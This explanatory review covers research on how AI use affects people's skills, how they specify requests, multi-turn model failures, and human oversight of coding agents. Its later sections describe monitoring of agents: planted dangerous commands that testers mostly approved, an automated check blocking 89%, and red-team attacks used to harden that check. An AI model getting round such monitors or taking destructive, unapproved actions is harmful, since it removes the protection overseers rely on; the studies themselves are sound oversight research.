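*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a game scored by how many discs a player held. The AI helped people while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterward. People who did better with its help tended to do worse alone. Only those who often explained their thinking to the AI while playing did clearly better later than people who had never had it.

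People don't always notice how little they have learned. In the disc game, those who had used the AI rated their unaided performance higher than the others did, though they hadn't played reliably better. The Middlebury students who had been allowed AI were more realistic. On average, they thought it had raised their scores by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual 5.1. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it thought it would have raised theirs by 25.

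### A decade of mathematics practice

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of similar effects outside experiments, in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program that serves more than four million students a year. The learning data cover 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025. ALEKS doesn't record whether a student has a chatbot open in another window, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem.

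A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. This is much harder with a graph problem, where the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on screen. A change in the students, the teaching or the program should affect both kinds of problem, whereas chatbots should mainly affect word problems.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, the time fell by 26.9% in college courses, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. It didn't change detectably among fifth-graders, who probably have less freedom to use a chatbot.

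Students might simply have become quicker at word problems. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues used a placement test that determines which college mathematics course a student may take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. The test also includes a few randomly assigned questions that measure how much students have retained.

| Word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | At home | Supervised |
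|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 11.6% less | No change |
| Odds of a correct answer | 85% higher | 25% lower |

If the students themselves had become faster, they would have been faster under supervision too. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would make students better at word problems at home but worse at them in a testing center.

A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer means a smaller fall in the share of right answers. If students used to get 60% of the questions right, they would now get about 53% right. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 6,698 answers, and the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

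The study's main weakness is that the practice times and the test results come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. The test results also go back only to 2020, so those from before ChatGPT come largely from the pandemic. Still, results for the two kinds of problem had moved in parallel until ChatGPT appeared, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

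Rismanchian and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that owns ALEKS, describe the pattern as cognitive surrender on a large scale. The records show how long students took, but not what they were thinking. A student who asked a chatbot to explain a problem might also have finished sooner.

### Whether doctors lose an established skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI is a video-analysis tool rather than a chatbot, and it marks possible growths during the examination. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of their skill.

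In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. They compared examinations without AI from the three months before the centers introduced it with examinations without AI from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

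These doctors already had the skill, so a failure to learn it can't explain the fall. But nobody assigned doctors or centers to AI at random, and no comparison group continued without it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and the season or some other change at the centers could also have affected the rate. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, and the link with AI remained.

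A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
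|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. This result is hard to interpret because they were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

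The experienced Norwegian doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. Their odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, but the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, so the Norwegian result makes a decline that large less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. AI had not helped these doctors find more growths, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

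AI may also help doctors who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of just six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own.

### Judging news after talking to an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's ability to tell real news from fake changes over a month of using a chatbot. The MIT team asked 67 people to take part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged four new ones alone. The chatbot searched the web and tried to persuade people of the right answer.

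People were on average 21 percentage points more accurate when they had the chatbot's help. Right after the conversations, they judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Press coverage linked from MIT News describes this as a 15% decline in people's ability to detect fake news.

But people also judged news alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot. Those judgments are a better test of lasting change, because people had last used the chatbot two weeks earlier. Accuracy on this test fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the larger drop may therefore have been temporary, caused by tiredness near the end of a 40-minute session or by having just relied on the chatbot.

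The study also had no group that did the same task without AI. People might have become bored and less careful by the third session anyway, or the later news items might have been harder. The clearest finding is that a month of being corrected by an accurate chatbot did not make people better at spotting fake news, although about a quarter of them were skeptical at first but came to feel that the AI was teaching them something.

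In the experiment, people later did better alone if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse if it had asked how confident they were. The researchers compared many conversation styles among few participants, so some of these links are probably coincidences. The benefit of guiding questions is more believable because it fits the results for hints in mathematics.

### From minutes to years

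The studies that tested people directly were much shorter than the years of reliance on AI that people usually worry about.

| Study | Time with AI | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | About 23 minutes | Immediately |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Same day and a week later |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions in four weeks | Every session |
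| Barcaui | About 3 hours in two weeks | 45 days later |
| Bastani and colleagues | Within one semester | Later exam |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to three months | During those months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor | Following months |

Kosmyna's essay study lasted four months, but it was small. Barcaui tested what students remembered after a long interval, but they had worked with ChatGPT for only a few hours, so the study doesn't show what happens to someone who uses it every day.

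Liu and colleagues warn that small losses could accumulate. This is possible, especially if someone never practices a skill again, but people may also notice that they are getting worse and start practicing, or learn to ask for explanations when they want to understand something. We therefore can't estimate the effect over a year by multiplying a ten-minute effect by the number of working days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they used it, but they neither lost skill nor learned anything measurable from it.

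Some skills people stop practicing may not be worth keeping. A florist who can no longer do long division in her head has lost little if she always has a calculator. It matters more if she can't tell when a tax bill is ten times too high, because she needs that skill to notice the AI's mistakes.

The studies that do cover several years have to infer who used AI. One uses the ALEKS data. Another, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but only if they had no link to the teams in two major contests that ban AI. Yao attributes this to those contests selecting people who use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. It is also possible that programmers good enough for such contests keep improving however they practice.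 Because Codeforces doesn't supervise its own contests, AI could have raised some users' scores there and hidden how little they had learned.

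## How well people tell an AI what they want

People still need to be able to describe a job when an AI does it for them. A chatbot can write a well-written email that is useless to the person who requested it because their request left out something important.

### The parts of a specification

A usable specification has four parts: the goal, the constraints, the context and a test of success. The context is the information about the situation that the AI needs but can't get on its own.

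Suppose a florist has bought a delivery van and types, "Write an email to my customers about our new delivery service." If she leaves out any detail the email needs, the chatbot could write a reasonable email that she can't use.

| Part | What she left out | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | She wants regular customers to order every week | A friendly announcement that doesn't ask anyone to order |
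| Constraints | She delivers only within ten miles | An offer to deliver anywhere in the city |
| Context | Many people on her list last bought funeral flowers | A cheerful message about treating a loved one |
| Test of success | A customer can order without phoning to ask anything | A well-written email with no prices |

Any of these could be a good email for another florist, so she may not notice that something is wrong. The test of success also helps her after the email is written. If she has decided that customers shouldn't need to phone, she has a reason to check the email for prices.

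Many requests don't need all four parts. Someone who asks for a synonym can judge the answer at a glance, and the florist may leave the tone open because she wants to see what the chatbot suggests. Leaving a part out causes trouble when she has a requirement the chatbot can't infer, including one she would realize she had if someone asked.

### Early studies of prompting

The first studies found that people new to chatbots often prompted them badly. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, a 2024 guide to prompting, cites Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) as showing that people who lacked AI expertise or prompted opportunistically were inefficient at getting language models to do their tasks.

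*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes how 16 people used an AI assistant to get help with software. One thought it worked the "same as a search engine". The two who broke the task into steps in their prompts got the output they wanted. Participants called the guidelines on prompting "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts. That is sensible for people who can recognize a good answer, but those asking for help with unfamiliar software often can't.

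*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why people find it hard to tell an AI what they want. It starts from an older idea in design, that people struggle to work out how to make a machine do something and then to understand what it has done. A chatbot makes the first step easier because it has no menus to learn. But people now have to imagine what to ask for, and they may not know what the AI can do, how to instruct it or what a good result would look like.

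Subramonyam and colleagues compare "Write a toast for Taylor" with a longer request that mentions a best friend's retirement party, a five-minute length, some humor and Taylor's golf. The longer request is much better, but it still includes no test of success, such as whether colleagues who barely know the speaker would get the jokes.

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares prompting to managing a team. A manager has to know the goal, divide it into tasks that other people can understand, judge the results with the right amount of confidence and change the plan if it isn't working. These demands are metacognitive, meaning that people have to monitor and control their own thinking. A florist who writes an email herself can work out its purpose as she writes. If a chatbot writes it, she has to know the purpose beforehand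 or notice that the draft lacks one.

Both papers are theoretical, so they give reasons why prompting is hard without measuring how often people fail.

Since then, the exact wording of a request has become less important. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, rewrote complete instructions as bullet points. Three of the weaker models they tested lost 8% to 14% of their score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. But *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, notes that slight rephrasing may still change the output and that even experienced users can find prompting hard.

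Even with a better model, the florist has to mention the funeral flowers or give the chatbot access to her order records, which it may not check. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the difficulty of imagining what to ask for as a problem to solve, through both better interfaces and models that understand people better.

### What people think but don't type

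*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared people's messages to a chatbot with their private thoughts. In the study, 1,058 people used a chatbot for two tasks they chose, with up to ten minutes for each. They wrote notes, which the chatbot couldn't see, on why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies.

One person asked for help preparing for a trip. Their notes showed that they were anxious because they had little experience traveling abroad. They found the chatbot's checklist generic and thought it overlooked the conference they were attending, but their next message asked only for a structured breakdown.

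Jin and colleagues had a language model score how fully each message covered the reason behind it, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22. Three leading models then tried to infer the reasons from the conversations, and their guesses averaged 2.93 out of 5 for similarity to what people had written.

A request with a low score wasn't necessarily bad. Someone who wants a soup recipe because they have a cold doesn't need to mention the cold. But many of the reasons were information that belongs in a specification. About 37% concerned the person's motivation or goal, 13% context and constraints, and 17% the content or style they expected.

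People also kept many complaints to themselves. Most of their reactions were positive, but the researchers found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes and 450 in the messages. Participants retried or revised an earlier task in 2.9% of messages and extended or built on one in 57.0%, though some of the latter could include corrections. Writing notes may have helped participants work out what they wanted, so people who don't write them might express even less.

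### When requirements arrive one at a time

People often add requirements as they go, and Tannenbaum found that their last message rarely repeats them all. This works as long as the chatbot keeps track of the earlier ones. To test whether chatbots do, Laban and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had another language model, acting as the user, reveal them over several messages.

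One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because eight melt every hour, so he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the melting might come up last. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to abandon that answer.

All 15 models did worse when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages, scoring 39% lower on average. When the researchers put the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording the instructions as pieces explains little of the loss.

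The models mostly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores (a good run) with the 10th percentile (a bad run). Good runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

The models tended to propose a full solution too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem.

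Newer models still have this weakness, although its size varies. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a 33% loss of accuracy in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 similar tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. The table shows two of the newer models.

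| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Programming | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Commands to other software | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% with several messages, even though they differ a lot in ability, so the way the test presents these tasks may be limiting all their scores.

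In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found a smaller loss on a different set of database questions, even though their simulated users also changed their minds and switched tasks. GPT-5.5's score fell from 80% to 71% on those questions, from 99% to 80.5% in maths and from 86% to 80% in software engineering.

Models can also make mistakes when a person considers a change and rejects it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user who is buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides to keep four. Such exchanges lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points compared with conversations in which the user only revealed the requirements. In about 60% of the new errors, the answer included the rejected change. If the florist asks whether to offer delivery within 15 miles and then decides against it, the email might still say 15 miles.

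Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers partly because of their own earlier replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Of the 595 wrong answers, 303 became right. But 195 of the 1,329 right answers became wrong, so the earlier replies sometimes contained useful work. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

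All these experiments used simulated users, so the loss with real people may be different. Laban and colleagues think it is larger, because their simulated users always provided all the necessary information eventually. But real people can object when the chatbot forgets a detail, such as the melting snowballs, which could make the loss smaller.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the conversation itself.

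Developers may be able to fix much of the drop in performance that occurs when users give a model information in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to perform 92% to 100% as well in this situation as when they received everything in one message. This supports the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user intends.

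People can get better results by restating all their requirements. When Laban's simulated user did this at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message at the start, so the repetition recovered only about half of the loss. The partial recovery fits the finding that a model's earlier replies can mislead it. The Decoder reports that the researchers advise asking the chatbot to summarize all the requests, then pasting the summary into a new chat. It helps to read the summary first, because it may list the chatbot's guesses as requirements.

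### Whether people learn to write better prompts

People can adapt their prompts to a new model quickly. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2023 experiment in which people had up to 25 minutes to recreate a picture with an image generator, using at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which they had. The analysis covers 1,893 participants.

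People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches. The average improvement was 0.0164 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out how much of this came from the model, Jahani and colleagues also ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This divides the improvement into two parts:

- **The better model** added 0.0084, which is how much the DALL-E 2 users' prompts improved when DALL-E 3 ran them.
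- **Different prompts** added 0.0079, which is how much better the DALL-E 3 users' prompts did than the DALL-E 2 users' prompts when DALL-E 3 ran both.

About half of the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from changes in what people wrote. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. When run on DALL-E 2, these longer prompts did no better than the ones DALL-E 2 users had written, which suggests that people had learned how much detail the newer model could use. The researchers found no clear sign that skilled participants gained more from adapting than others did.

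However, the experiment removed the hardest part of specifying what you want. Unlike the florist, who has no finished email to copy, participants had a picture on the screen as both a goal and a test of success, so they only had to describe what they saw.

Another group used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. This reduced the benefit of the newer model by 58%, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. A current model would probably rewrite prompts better, but it would still have to guess the details of a picture it couldn't see.

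*From Offloading to Engagement* (2025) describes a trial of structured prompting with 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Experts rated the reasoning in answers that people wrote without AI, with AI but no guidance, and with AI and structured prompting. Using AI without guidance encouraged people to offload their thinking and did not improve their reasoning. With structured prompting, they offloaded less and reasoned better.

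The structure may have helped mainly by making people think about the problem before they asked for an answer. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that they had learned to specify what they want. To test that, researchers would have to remove the structure and see whether people still included their goals and constraints.

### Does conversation teach people to specify?

Seeing a draft can help people notice what they left out. If the draft of the florist's email offers delivery across the city, she will probably remember the ten-mile limit and may include it next time. Jahani's participants adapted through this kind of trial and error in under half an hour. Longer-term Claude users also succeed somewhat more often than newer ones, though they may have worked differently from the start.

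But a draft helps only with the gaps it reveals. The florist can see that "anywhere in the city" is wrong, but a cheerful email won't remind her of the customers who last bought funeral flowers. If she doesn't think of them, she will accept the chatbot's tone and conclude that her short request was good enough. A draft can also limit what people consider, because people tend to fixate on the first examples they see, as Subramonyam and colleagues point out. People who keep their dissatisfaction to themselves, as many of Jin's participants did, also get less practice at putting it into words.

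The chatbot's defaults are often helpful, because few people want to choose every detail of an email. They do harm when someone would have chosen differently but didn't realize there was a choice.

A clarifying question can reveal that choice. Asking "How far do you deliver?" lets the florist set the limit before the chatbot guesses it, and shows her a kind of detail to include in a request. Asking "Who is on your mailing list?" might remind her of the funeral customers, which the draft wouldn't do. The librarians Taylor interviewed had learned to ask about purpose for much the same reason.

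A chatbot's questions have drawbacks too. Someone who gets used to answering them may never learn to think of the requirements without help. The chatbot also decides what to ask and fills in the rest with its own defaults. After answering five questions, the florist might assume she has covered everything important.

Models have often answered when they should have asked. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) scored models on whether they held back from answering when they should. Most scored only about 0.2 to 0.4, though these models are now old.

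Models tend to do worse when requirements are spread over several messages, as happens when a chatbot asks questions one at a time. A chatbot should probably ask its most important questions together, before it writes anything, and then combine the answers into one complete request for the person to correct. Experiments that split instructions across messages support using a single request, but they didn't test whether the questions would teach people anything.

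None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether years of using chatbots make them better or worse at saying what they want. Jahani and colleagues suggest tracking people over time in future research. Hicke and Tomlinson's six months of Copilot data don't answer this, because sentence length doesn't show whether a request is complete. Researchers could test it better by following new users for several years and occasionally having them write instructions for someone who can't ask questions. They could then count the requirements each user had but forgot to mention.

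## Whether people can keep supervising AI output

People who specify a job badly can still rescue it if they judge the result well. A common worry is that relying on AI gradually takes this ability away. The worry is easier to assess as a series of steps:

- People check AI output less than they would check other material.
- They get less practice at the work they hand over.
- Checking work well requires skills that practice maintains.
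- AI systems take on longer jobs, and the results become harder to judge.
- People's supervision of AI therefore gets weaker.

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people check less, but the evidence from everyday life is patchy because most checks leave no record. People who delegate work they used to do almost by definition practice it less. How much this harms them is less clear. People often learn less when an AI does the practice for them, but studies of experienced doctors have had mixed results on whether they lose a skill they already have.

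There is good evidence that AI jobs are getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or someone interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. But longer work isn't always harder to judge. A florist can more easily tell whether a long program prints her labels correctly than whether one paragraph of tax advice is right.

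The claim that checking requires skills people maintain through practice is plausible, but it is the weakest step in the argument. The colonoscopy studies counted the growths that doctors found on their own, not the AI mistakes they noticed. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did worst on questions about debugging after using AI, which is closer to a test of checking, but they were learning something new and had no established skill to lose. A direct test would count the AI errors caught by people who had stopped practicing and by people who had continued.

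### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument is much older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the operators of an industrial plant when a control system takes over its normal running. The operators still have to watch the system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes both jobs harder:

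- **Taking over.** Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.
- **Staying alert.** Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
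- **Judging decisions.** A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

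Bainbridge's proposed remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, training them on simulators and designing systems that fail obviously. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

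Plant operators may have only seconds to react, but the florist can take all evening to read a delivery plan. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The comparison with automated plants is therefore closest when AI produces work faster than people can read it, as it often does in software development.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

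Software is the best-observed case because programming tools record who approved a change, who commented on it and whether someone later undid it. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
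| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as active monitoring.

The interruptions are weak evidence of this. The Decoder notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users already had what they needed.

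The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The figures cover people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Whether fewer approvals mean neglect depends on how much protection the approvals gave. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge would have expected.

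An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to just under 90%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its product needs fewer interruptions. Even so, the result suggests that people who stop approving every command often give up very little protection.

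People seem to pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Reading the plan instead of each action could be a better way to supervise, provided the agent follows the plan and something else catches dangerous actions.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Because of this change, how often people let the agent act without asking will be weaker evidence of their own choices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

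### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

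| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI raised output by about half. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

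Pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much detailed work as they used to, spread over far more code. Some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

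Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers only undo mistakes they have noticed. The measures also miss service failures and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

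Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. A company could lose some of that knowledge over several years without having to undo more changes than before, and notice only when an unusual fault occurs and nobody understands the part that failed.

Comments declined similarly at other organizations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for the rest. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers had less time for everything, though some changes in the second group may also have involved undetected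 AI use.

### Students who couldn't judge their own code

People can also lose track of code they produced themselves. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The students spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed them and held four focus groups.

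Many students didn't know the programming tools, and the early deadlines were tight. Some used AI to get the project running and ended up with code they couldn't understand. When it failed, they couldn't find the cause, so they asked the AI again. One student described getting a new error after every change and not knowing whether this was progress.

Some students also used AI to do the checking. One student, when asked about verifying an answer, described trying a second model, which gave similar answers. For another student, a second model found a fault that the student had not been able to work out alone. Several students lost interest in code that no longer felt like their own, and Cassee and colleagues think this gave them even less reason to learn how it worked.

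Osmani (2026), a software engineer, describes the same trap in *Cognitive Surrender*. Once someone accepts code they don't understand, they can't judge the next change to it without first going back to understand what they skipped. This account is based on experience, but it explains how people can come to rely on AI more even if their general skill stays the same.

Other students kept control, including one who had used the same tools in a job and reviewed everything the AI wrote. Others regained it after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and taught a session on working with AI. They asked the AI for small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code and had it explain the result.

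The study had no comparison group, and the researchers chose not to count how many students fell into the cycle. Some students also found the project pointless, which may have reduced their interest with or without AI. The students' accounts support the idea that people need knowledge to check work. But these students had never learned the tools, so they resemble Bainbridge's later generations of operators more than experts whose skills have faded.

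### Relying on experts

Long before AI, people approved work they couldn't have done themselves. The florist doesn't recalculate her accountant's figures. She relies on the accountant's qualifications and reputation, and on accountants having to answer for their mistakes. A chatbot has no license that can be revoked, so she has to rely more on its past performance. Past performance can mislead her, because a chatbot may answer one question correctly and fail at a very similar one.

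In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) agrees that executives have long based decisions on other people's analysis, but is concerned that important caveats can disappear before it reaches them. Suppose an analyst finds that an electric van can complete a delivery route if the weather is mild. An AI summarizes the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive orders ten vans. Each may do a competent job, but if the condition about mild weather is left out, the vans may run out of charge in cold weather.

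This can happen without AI, but AI makes it faster and easier to produce summaries of summaries. Hill offers a theory and doesn't measure how often caveats get lost. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly argues that an organization can keep a human reviewer in name while that person lacks the time, evidence or authority to object. A doubled workload, like the one in the study by He and colleagues, could put a reviewer in that position.

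Relying on experts therefore works best when someone tracks the expert's record, preserves the caveats and has the power to reject the advice. Human experts usually work within professions and companies that do at least some of this, but a florist who asks a chatbot for tax advice has to do it herself.

### Other AIs as checkers

Other AIs can help with checking, and developers already use them this way. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Most (89%) checked whether the AI's comments were valid, and one developer did so by looking at the exact line of code a comment referred to.

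Boredom doesn't affect an AI checker. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But it was looking for something fairly clear, namely actions that could destroy data, couldn't be reversed or reached outside the user's own systems. A program can pass such a check without doing what the user wanted.

Two AIs may also make the same mistake. Suppose 10 out of 100 letters contain an error, and a second AI normally catches 80% of errors. If the two models err independently, two bad letters get through. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the second AI misses those five and catches four of the other five, so six bad letters get through. The student whose second model gave similar answers may have had this problem.

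Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, and the same question applies to an AI checker. One answer is to plant errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with made-up attacks, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. People still had to decide what counted as an attack, but they didn't have to read every command.

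### Tests instead of reading

People can often test work without reading it. Osmani recommends that developers accept an agent's work only with evidence, such as a test that runs or a screenshot, and keep changes small enough to read. A test can be easier to understand than the code, so it could let someone with less programming skill supervise more work.

But a test covers only what someone thought to include. Suppose the florist asks an agent for a program to plan her deliveries. She tests that every order appears exactly once and that every address is within ten miles. The program passes both tests but schedules the flowers for a two o'clock funeral to arrive at four. She also needed to test that flowers arrive before the service, and thinking of that test required some knowledge of funerals rather than programming.

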